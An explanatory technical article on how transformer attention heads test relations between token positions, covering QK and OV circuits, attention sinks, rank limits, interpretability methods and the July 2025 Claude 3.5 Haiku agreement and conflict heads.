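# Which properties attention heads check and how their output circuits represent the result

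## How an attention head compares two positions and writes a result

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. At each position in a text, the head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and copies a transformed version of the information there to the current position. Researchers have found heads whose weights depend on whether two pieces of text fit together. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Some attend from a stated colour to the word "banana" when the colour is yellow, and others do so when it is red. Later layers use this difference when the model answers whether the stated colour is correct.

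The properties an attention head can check depend on how it turns two vectors into one number and on what then happens to that number. The usual terms "attending", "reading" and "writing" refer to multiplications and additions.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The divisions can look arbitrary. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku receives the year 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", according to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for inspecting heads.

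Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The vectors in the original transformer (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*) had 512 entries; those in large current models have thousands. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). The attention block has several heads running in parallel and is the only part that moves information between positions. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time.

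Both blocks add their results to the vector without erasing its earlier contents. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which does no processing itself. Layers pass information to one another by adding to the stream and taking linear projections of it. Anything a head adds stays there until a later component cancels it. By the middle of a model, the vector at "banana" holds the word's identity along with whatever earlier layers computed about the word and its context.

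### The score, the softmax and the output

Four learned matrices define a head. Call the position doing the reading $i$ (the query position) and the position being read $j$ (the key position), with residual stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a query, $W_K$ turns $x_j$ into a key, and the attention score is their dot product, divided by a constant:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

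Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in each query and key vector, 64 in the original transformer. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because the variance of the dot product of two random vectors grows with $d$, and very large scores stall training.

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are each a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs, with one part from each side. For example, a "yellow" component at the query and a "banana" component at the key contribute one term, which may be positive or negative, and the head can compare the two properties through that term. This description is simplified, because many real models rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, and most rescale the residual stream before a head reads it.

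A softmax then converts the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The sum runs only up to $i$ because this kind of language model blocks attention to later tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one, so a good match at one position gets little attention if another position scores higher. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A higher, and that their method would miss this logic because it examines one query and one key at a time.

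Because a head's attention weights must sum to one, a head without a match still has to put its weight somewhere. It often goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues observed that the vectors a head reads at such positions are small, so heavy attention there adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

The two remaining matrices determine what the head writes. $W_V$ extracts a value from the attended position and $W_O$ maps it back into the residual stream:

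$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The head adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The query and key weights form the QK circuit, and the value and output weights form the OV circuit. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) also describes the QK circuit as selecting the source of the information and the OV circuit as copying the content into the current position.

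### The query does not enter the OV circuit

The term $W_{OV}\,x_j$ does not depend on $x_i$. Once the softmax has fixed how much attention position $j$ receives, Elhage et al. describe its effect on the output as "solely a function of that source token". The result of a comparison can therefore affect the head's output only through how much attention each position receives.

In an invented example, one prompt asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow and another asks whether it is red. A head divides its attention between "banana" and a first token whose value is close to zero. The weight on "banana" is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the score for "banana" minus the score for the first token. If $\Delta$ is 3 for "yellow" and −3 for "red", the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The vector at "banana" is identical in both prompts, because "banana" comes before the colour and later tokens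 cannot affect earlier positions. The head therefore writes the same direction each time, about twenty times more strongly for yellow. If the rest of the attention went to a token with a sizeable value, the direction would change too, because the head would also write that token's content.

The same separation causes characteristic errors. Elhage and colleagues trained one-layer models without feed-forward blocks and found heads that attend from "in" or "at" to "keep", as in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Reading "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit receives no information about "in" or "at", a single head that makes both correct phrases more likely must also do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

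Deeper models can correct this outside the head, because the query token's own content is still in the residual stream at position $i$ and a later feed-forward block can combine it with what the head added. On its own, a head that attends on agreement produces a strong signal for agreement and a weak one for conflict. A model that needs a strong signal for conflict therefore needs either a second head that attends on conflict or later layers that respond when the agreement signal is missing.

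Some recent architectures change the formula. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate after the softmax step, and *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar one. The gate multiplies the head's output by a number between zero and one, which the model computes from the query position's own vector. Because the gate can shrink the output directly, the head has less need to put attention on a token that contributes little. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in one set of experiments. The gate also gives the query a second way to influence the output, but it depends on the query position alone, so it cannot by itself represent the result of comparing two positions.

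### Induction heads, and what counts as checking

The most familiar head that compares two positions is the induction head, known from early work on small models. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A occurs again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

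Elhage and colleagues traced the mechanism in a two-layer model. When B follows A, a head in the first layer copies A's identity to B's position. When A appears again, the query of an induction head in the second layer matches that information in the key at B's position, and the head's OV circuit copies B. If A has not appeared earlier, the induction head attends to the first token and has almost no effect. The heads also worked on sequences of random tokens, so memorised word pairs cannot explain the behaviour.

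Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. They found strong causal evidence that induction heads help small models use earlier text to predict later text. For large models, the evidence was weaker and mostly correlational.

Newer work shows that heads can match positions on abstract properties. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. A query-side component for the vowel sound at the end of a line interacts with a key-side component for "newline after an 'ee' sound". The head then just promotes a line break, which is as simple an output as in literal induction. A sophisticated comparison in the QK circuit can thus occur with a very simple OV circuit, so we can infer little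 about one from the other.

A head checks a property when its attention rises or falls depending on whether a relation between the query and key contents holds, and later layers use that change as information about the relation. Copying heads don't meet the second condition, even when their attention depends on a match. For example, an induction head compares positions, but later layers use the token it copies.

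A head can also appear to check a property when it is only reading a result computed in earlier layers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, certain heads attend to the option "1945". Kamath and colleagues found that they do so largely because a "correct answer" component is already active there, so whatever comparison linked 1945 to the question happened before these heads ran.

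Attention may track a relation without affecting the model's output. The value at the attended position may be tiny, or later components may cancel the head's output or not read the direction it writes to. An attention pattern alone cannot distinguish these cases from a genuine check, so the evidence must also cover what happens after the head.

### Tools for finding out what a head does

To say that a score depends on "yellow" and "banana", researchers need to find such concepts inside a vector. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a recognisable concept. Single entries of the vector often respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation, given in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

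Researchers usually recover features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity of the dictionary. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress that the method yields only one of many possible sparse descriptions, and that a good label predicts when a feature is active without showing that the model uses it.

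Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with a chosen activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Inserting activations from a working prompt into a run on a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while inserting corrupted activations into a working run shows which are necessary. If an output requires two components together, restoring either alone does nothing, though corrupting either breaks it. This is a real risk in studies of comparison, because a comparison always draws on two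 positions.

Patching shows that changing an activation changes the output on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues are stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda about what else can be concluded from it. In their view, patching does not establish that a component is necessary for a particular answer, or that no other pathway could have the same effect.

Ablation disables a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If performance drops, the behaviour relied on the component, at least on the prompts tested. If performance doesn't drop, the component may still have contributed, because other heads sometimes make up for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

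Steering adds or subtracts a feature direction while the model runs. Kamath and colleagues used it to study induction, with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". At the token "Sally", they suppressed features for "name of an aunt or uncle", but only in the inputs to the QK circuits of selected heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention fixed. Steering proves that a direction can control behaviour, but not that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept, since one direction may mix several concepts.

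No single result settles what a component does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples outside the original set. Few studies meet all four criteria. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the reported evidence supports.

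Kamath and colleagues tentatively concluded that the heads in the banana example use their QK circuits to check whether features at two positions fit together. They left open which kinds of property these heads can check for, and exactly what the OV circuit takes as input when it produces the signals that later layers turn into "correct" or "incorrect".

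## Mathematical and weight-level evidence on what a head can test

An attention head computes each score from only two residual stream vectors and the matrix $W_{QK}$, so the form of that matrix limits which relations the head can test in a single step.

### The score as a sum of products

$W_{QK}$ has a row and a column for every entry of the residual stream, but it is the product of two much narrower matrices, so its rank (the number of independent directions it responds to) cannot exceed the dimension of the head's queries and keys. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, note that this dimension is between 64 and 128 in most transformers, although the residual stream has 8,192 entries in one of Meta's LLaMA models.

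A matrix of rank $r$ has a singular value decomposition, which splits it into $r$ pairs of directions. Leaving out the constant divisor, the score becomes

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

Here $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is the matching direction on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is a positive strength. Each term multiplies one number from the query position by one number from the key position. A head with 64-dimensional queries adds up at most 64 such products, so anything it tests about a pair of positions must be expressible as that sum.

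Suppose every feature has its own direction, at right angles to the others. To test whether two positions hold the same feature, a head needs the same direction on both sides of $W_{QK} = \sum_a f_a f_a^{\top}$, which gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. To test whether two different features fit together, it needs a learned table, $W_{QK} = \sum_{a,b} c_{ab}\, f_a g_b^{\top}$, in which $c_{ab}$ could be positive for "yellow" with "banana" and negative for "red" with "banana". Luger and colleagues describe induction heads as also relying on pairs of different features, such as "current token is X" with "token after X".

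Reversing the sign of either matrix produces a test for mismatch. With the table reversed, "red" and "banana" get a positive score because their original score was negative. With the identity matrix reversed, a match scores −1 and every mismatch scores 0. The head then attends less to matches than to mismatches, but whether it attends to a particular mismatch depends on the other tokens available.

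Training can produce a negative multiple of the identity matrix. Amsel and colleagues trained small transformers on sets of 16 random points on a sphere in 64 dimensions. For each point, the model had to output the point farthest from it. In one-layer models with full-rank heads, the learned matrix was very close to $-cI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ was above 1,000. This is a nearly pure mismatch test, though the task rewarded attention to opposite vectors, which is more specific than attention to different ones.

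### What eigenvalues indicate

If $v$ is a unit-length eigenvector of $W_{QK}$ with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $v^{\top} W_{QK}\, v = \lambda$, so two positions that both consist of $v$ have a score of $\lambda$. Positions with similar contents tend to attend to each other if the head's nonzero eigenvalues are mainly positive, and tend not to if they are mainly negative.

A random matrix has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, so a strong skew is unlikely to arise by chance. Elhage and colleagues used this to check their account of induction heads. They found that the matrix comparing the current token with the token just before the key position had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as the account predicts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found that eigenvalues skew positive for concordance heads, which attend when features fit together, and negative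 for discordance heads, which attend when features clash.

The skew describes average behaviour. Elhage and colleagues warn that eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, so a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still have the opposite of the expected effect on some tokens.

A larger problem is that eigenvalues can miss heads that test compatibility. A single table entry $f g^{\top}$ has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to $f \cdot g$. If the directions for "yellow" and "banana" are perpendicular, that eigenvalue is zero however strongly the head responds to the pair. If every query-side direction in a table is perpendicular to every key-side direction, all of the table's eigenvalues are zero. The skew in Claude 3.5 Haiku must therefore come from something else. Perhaps earlier layers have already added a "yellow" component at "banana", so that the heads compare colour with colour.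 The skew could also reflect comparisons unrelated to bananas.

Singular vectors give more detail because they keep the query and key sides separate. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine between the two singular vectors in each query-key pair and averaged the cosines, weighted by singular value. An average near 1 means tokens attend to similar tokens, 0 means they attend to tokens with unrelated features, and a negative value means they attend to opposites. The numerator of this average, $\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k\cdot v_k$, equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the two summaries are closely related.

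Across 16 image models, the average was high in early layers and generally fell in later ones, reaching about 0 in the middle layers of some models. In a separate test on pictures of one odd object among similar ones, most of the models showed a matching trend, with early layers attending mostly within the same kind of object and deeper layers attending more to the background or to different objects. A table of associations would also produce an average near 0, so this result is not evidence for the more specific claim that a head tests for conflict.

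### Competition and the attention sink

Only differences between scores affect attention. If every score rises by 10, the attention weights stay the same, so no particular score means "match" by itself.

The concordance head in the invented banana example scores +3 for a fitting colour and −3 for a clashing one, against 0 for the sink. Its weights depend heavily on what else is in the text:

| Situation | "Banana" | Other words | Sink |
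|---|---|---|---|
| Colour fits | 0.95 | none present | 0.05 |
| Colour clashes | 0.05 | none present | 0.95 |
| Colour fits, but another word scores +5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Colour clashes, and 19 other words also score −3 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Colour clashes, with no sink | 1.00 | none present | none present |

A discordance head, with the signs reversed, gives "banana" an attention weight of 0.05 when the colour fits and 0.95 when it clashes. Both heads need the sink for the output to show the result of the test, because without it a single candidate receives all the attention whether it passes or fails.

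The sink works as a threshold. If it scores $b$ and its value vector is close to zero, the share of attention that reaches the other positions is

$$1 - A_{\text{sink}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-b)}}, \qquad L = \log \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} e^{s_{ij}}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence for models with an artificial sink, a learned number in the softmax denominator. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives the same form for ordinary models in which the first token is the sink, by approximating that token's value vector as zero. The threshold in an ordinary model is a query-key score, so it can vary with the query, whereas the learned number is fixed for each head.

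$L$ combines all the competing scores and grows with their number. Twenty words that each score −3 give an $L$ of about 0, so half the attention in the fourth row goes to words that all failed the test. A head that separates matches from mismatches cleanly in a short prompt may do so less cleanly in a long one, unless its scores are more extreme or its threshold is higher.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a marked trigger position and zero everywhere else. It proves that any single-layer softmax model that solves this task almost perfectly must place nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token whenever there is no trigger. For models with several layers, it proves only that at least one layer shows sink behaviour at some position without a trigger. The task resembles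 that of a head that should write only when a condition holds, but the condition here is a marker on the query token, not a relation between two tokens.

In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a learned sink absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, while other heads continued to use the first token. To find a head's threshold in such a model, researchers would have to look at both the learned sink and the first token.

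### Matching pairs and matching triples

An attention score compares two positions, but many relations in text involve more than two. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied this difference with sequences of $N$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$. In their Match2 task, the model must report, for each number, whether adding some number from the sequence gives a multiple of $M$. Match3 is the same task, except that two numbers from the sequence are added.

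One head is enough for Match2, with queries and keys of only three dimensions, as long as $M$ grows no faster than a power of $N$. The construction places each number $x$ on a circle at the angle $\theta = 2\pi x/M$. The cosine of the sum of two angles is largest when the numbers add up to a multiple of $M$, and

$$\cos(\theta_i+\theta_j) = \cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j - \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j$$

The right-hand side is a sum of two products, which is a form an attention score can take. So a head doesn't need a separate dimension for every value it compares, if earlier computation has arranged the values suitably. Numbers without a partner attend to a blank token.

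With $M = 100$, a sum that misses by one scores only 0.2% less than an exact match, so the head must multiply its scores by about 1,500 to separate the two by 3 points. The example also shows another limitation of the eigenvalue reading. In its simplest form, the matrix for this test has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size, so a head could test the relation perfectly and show no skew.

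For Match3, Sanford and colleagues proved that a single layer fails for sufficiently large $N$ if

$$m\,p\,H \le \frac{cN}{\log\log N}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the number of dimensions in each, $p$ is the number of bits per stored value and $c$ is a fixed constant. The proof treats attention as communication between two people who each hold part of the input. If a small layer could solve Match3, they could use it to find out whether two sets overlap by exchanging fewer bits than that problem requires.

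*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) contains a related theorem. Its proof fixes the number at the query position to 1, so the model must determine whether any two of the other numbers sum to −1 modulo $M$. This is difficult because the head compares its query with one key at a time and never compares two keys with each other.

These theorems apply to one layer of standard attention, and Sanford and colleagues require the right answer on every possible input. The limits hold even if the feed-forward blocks have unlimited power. The theorems describe how the required size grows but give little information about ordinary sizes. For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers has $mpH = 65{,}536$, but $c$ has no stated value, so the bound gives no firm prediction for a text of a few thousand tokens.

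Experiments with trained models are consistent with the theorems. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) compared standard attention on Match3 with an architecture that stores a vector for every pair of positions. The pairwise architecture did better in shallow models, even with equal computing budgets. All the architectures performed poorly when training data was very scarce.

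### How earlier layers reduce three parts to two

A second layer solves many problems of this kind. Sanford and colleagues consider a version of Match3 in which the two partners must be neighbours. The first layer adds each number to its neighbour and stores the sum at one of the two positions. The second layer needs only a Match2 test between the current number and a stored sum. Two layers with one head each are enough, again with three dimensions. In a language model where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the later neighbour would have to hold the sum.

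Sanford and colleagues suggest that language models handle a subject, verb and object in a similar way, first combining two of them and then adding the third. In another example, Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether 18+5=23, the comparison between "23" and "5" uses a feature at "23" for numbers separated by an interval of 5. Part of the relation is therefore already present before the head compares the two numbers.

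In another of their constructions, the head tests nothing. If all three numbers lie within a window of fixed width, a head can copy the whole window into one position, and the feed-forward block after it can check for a matching triple. The head's attention then depends only on position. A model's correct judgments of three-part statements therefore don't show whether it contains a head that tests a relation or just heads that gather the parts for a later block.

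Sanford and colleagues conjecture that without such hints, even multi-layer transformers cannot solve Match3 efficiently. They give a heuristic argument but no proof. They also doubt that language modelling needs the unrestricted version of the task, since most practical problems seem to break down into pairs.

### What low rank rules out

Amsel and colleagues found a limit that applies even to pairs. In their task, the model receives a query vector and several candidate vectors, all on a sphere, and must return the candidate nearest to the query. A single full-rank head can do this to any accuracy and for any number of candidates, with $W_{QK}$ proportional to the identity matrix.

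Heads of lower rank do badly, and adding more of them helps surprisingly little. Let $D$ be the dimension of the vectors, $r$ the rank of each head and $\epsilon$ the acceptable squared error. In high dimensions, a single layer needs very roughly $(D/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ heads. For very small errors, the number grows exponentially with the missing rank. The proof needs only two candidates, drawn at random and at right angles to each other. It also holds if each head sets its attention by a rule other than a dot product, as long as the rule depends on the keys through only $r$ dimensions.

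The theorem depends on symmetry, since the vectors vary equally in all $D$ directions and every direction affects distance, while each head can use only $r$ of them. The residual stream of a language model lacks this symmetry, and a head that tests colours needs only the directions for colours. The theorem is therefore a serious limit on testing whether two positions agree in every respect, but a weak one on testing particular properties. Amsel and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that a rank of about $\log N$ is enough to produce any sparse attention pattern over $N$ positions.

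The experiments trained standard transformers on the farthest-point task, with $D = 64$. One-layer models failed to learn the task accurately even with 128 heads of rank 32. Adding layers reduced the gap but did not close it, and in two-layer models the low-rank heads performed worse as the number of points increased.

Depth can make up for low rank in at least one case, when there are two candidates. A random rank-one head picks the right one slightly more than half the time, and a second layer can take a majority vote over many such heads. The construction uses on the order of $D^3/\epsilon^2$ heads and extra dimensions to label the candidates. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank model of fixed size works for every number of candidates.

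### Finding the dimensions a trained head uses

The theorems leave open how many dimensions real heads devote to a property. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, measure this from a model's queries and keys. Their method has four steps:

1. For each query $q$, choose a key $k^+$ that matches it on the property of interest and a key $k^-$ that does not, keeping everything else as equal as possible.
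2. Multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives the matrix $q k^{\top}$, and average this matrix over the matching pairs and over the non-matching pairs.
3. Subtract one average from the other: $\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{+\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{-\top}]$. Whatever the two kinds of pair have in common cancels.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition to $\Delta C$. The number of singular values that make up 99% of its squared size is an estimate of how many dimensions the property occupies. The singular vectors give its directions among the queries and among the keys.

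The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ sum to the average difference in $q \cdot k$ between matching and non-matching pairs. The method therefore decomposes the score gap that a head needs for a test.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads they had trained. Each head had to retrieve a label from the one position, out of 16, whose two hidden variables matched the query's. Whenever the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the correct number for each. Otherwise, the variables shared dimensions and the estimates became unreliable.

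They also swapped parts of the keys between the correct position and another one. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention to the other position, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less.

In these toy heads, the hidden variables entered the query and the keys through different random matrices, so the two sides had little in common in the head's input. Training still aligned them in the query and key vectors. A head can therefore test for the *same* property on both sides even when its weights look like a table of unrelated features, and the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ could easily fail to show this.

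Lee and colleagues then applied the method to two open models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Their detailed results for Llama begin with filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each occupied a single dimension. Queries for a category lined up with the keys of its members. Swapping the keys' components in these five dimensions moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, much more than swapping them in five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads also use features the method missed.

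Other heads identify which box holds an object after a text has listed nine objects and their boxes. The model can find the box by the object's position in the list or by its identity. The position component usually took up two or three dimensions, and the identity component took up nine or ten. Swapping one component moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

These numbers are small next to the 128 dimensions of a Llama 3.1-8B head, so the limit on rank allows many such tests in one head. However, the method finds only properties that a researcher has thought of in advance. In the toy heads, training sometimes split a variable into smaller independent parts, so the variables a researcher chooses may not match the units the model uses.

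The category result also leaves open how much of the test happens in the head. A single "fruit" dimension at "apple" implies that earlier layers have already classified the apple. The head compares a requested category with a stored one, which is simpler than deciding whether an apple is a fruit. The interventions measured only where attention went, so they do not establish what later layers did with the result.

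### Tracing the signals that cause attention

Lee and colleagues start from a property and look for its dimensions, whereas Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, start from one instance of attention on one prompt. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to that position. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC).

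The attention a position receives depends on the scores of the other positions too, so the method replaces the softmax with a simpler quantity, the score of the chosen position minus the average score of the others. This difference is always positive if the position receives more than an equal share of the attention. The singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ splits the difference into terms, and a few of these usually account for the total. The method then traces those few terms back to the earlier components that contributed to them.

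The results show that the signals directing attention to sinks were on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced an improved version called ACC++. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight, then removes them, starting with the largest effect, until the weight falls below a threshold. The original method used a simpler quantity, which led it to include components that the attention did not depend on.

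The resulting circuits are much smaller. In one test task, the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The average number of connections on this task fell from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 Small. Most signals used only one singular direction, so one instance of attention often depends on very few of the products in the score.

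To find out what the signals represent, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. A judge model then used the description to pick out those texts from random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge did reliably better than chance, which is a lenient criterion. By this measure, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The share was lowest in the largest of the three models, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to identify what heads test in much larger models.

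The same head can receive different signals on different prompts. In GPT-2, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the two names. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to a language. A subspace found on one kind of prompt therefore does not reliably show everything a head can test.

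ACC++ selects signals by their effect on attention, so a signal in its circuits may have no effect on the answer. Franco and colleagues tested this separately by removing signals on the names task. The removals often changed the model's performance measurably, even though the residual stream kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with its original state. This change in performance is good evidence that the model uses these signals. But the task only requires the model to pick a name and copy it, so the result is not evidence that heads check properties.

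## Feature attribution in Claude 3.5 Haiku: heads that detect agreement and conflict

The July 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Kamath and colleagues remains the most detailed account of heads that check a property in a production model. It traces the result of a comparison from the attention scores to the model's answer. The evidence comes from two pairs of yes-or-no questions, one about the colour of a banana and the other about a sum.

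### Why earlier attribution graphs missed the comparison

Four months earlier, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) had introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrives at one output on one prompt. Most of a graph's nodes are active features, and its edges give the amount that each feature adds to later ones. The method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce their output from a small number of active features, and freezes the attention weights at their values from the original run. With the weights held constant, the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so it is clear how much each one contributed.

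The graph shows what information moved between positions but not why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues described prompts on which this made their graphs "essentially useless". On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for example, the graph traced the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but left out the match with "Aunt". The graph also adds up the contributions of all heads, so edges that depend on different heads can look the same.

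Frozen attention is a particular problem for comparisons. The vector at "banana" is the same in both banana questions, so the answers can differ only because of the colour token's content or because later positions attend differently to earlier ones. A graph with frozen attention cannot explain why attention differs.

### QK attributions and head loadings

Kamath and colleagues added two measurements. The first, QK attribution, splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which let them write the vector at position $i$ as

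$$x_i = \sum_m a_m(i)\, f_m + b + e_i$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $a_m(i)$ is how active it is at position $i$, $b$ is a constant bias, and $e_i$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the features miss. Substituting this expression for both vectors in the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left[\sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\,a_n(j)\; f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e\right]$$

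*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion without the error terms.

Suppose "yellow" has an activation of 2 at the query, "banana" has an activation of 3 at the key, and the head's weight for this pair is 0.5 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The pair then adds 3 to the score. If "red" has an activation of 2 at the query instead, and its weight with "banana" is −0.5, the pair subtracts 3.

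The terms with a bias on the query side raise attention to a key feature whatever the query contains. In some of the heads in the "Aunt" prompts, terms of this kind raised attention to names.

Several independent interactions can contribute to one attention score. In a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features at the query interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features at the key. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also interacted with each other across the two positions. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, were weak, so the score combined at least two separate matches.

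The terms add up exactly to the score, but the softmax also depends on the scores at other positions. The method provides attributions for those positions too, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important cases where a negative term stopped a head from attending somewhere, so they had to look for them by hand.

The second measurement, head loading, gives each head's share of an edge in the graph. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

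$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\,\bigl(f_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h} f_s\bigr)\, A_{ij}^{h}$$

The bracket measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $A_{ij}^{h}$ is the head's attention weight. A head has a large loading only if it attends to the source position and its OV circuit writes in the direction of the target. The loadings of all the heads in the layer sum to the part of the edge that passes through attention. The rest passes through the feed-forward block or stays in the residual stream.

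This calculation requires features at every layer. If the source and target were several layers apart, information could travel between them through many chains of heads. With 32 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, three layers allow $33^3 = 35{,}937$ routes. Features at every layer restrict each edge to a single step, but the edges that pass through feed-forward blocks are then no longer linear, so they may describe only the behaviour on the prompt being analysed.

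### The banana prompt

Both prompts include an instruction to answer yes or no. Haiku answers "Yes" when the stated colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when it is red. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence that it does this.

Tracing the graph backwards from each answer shows that "Yes" depended on "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a "discordant statements" feature. Each of these features was active in only one of the two prompts.

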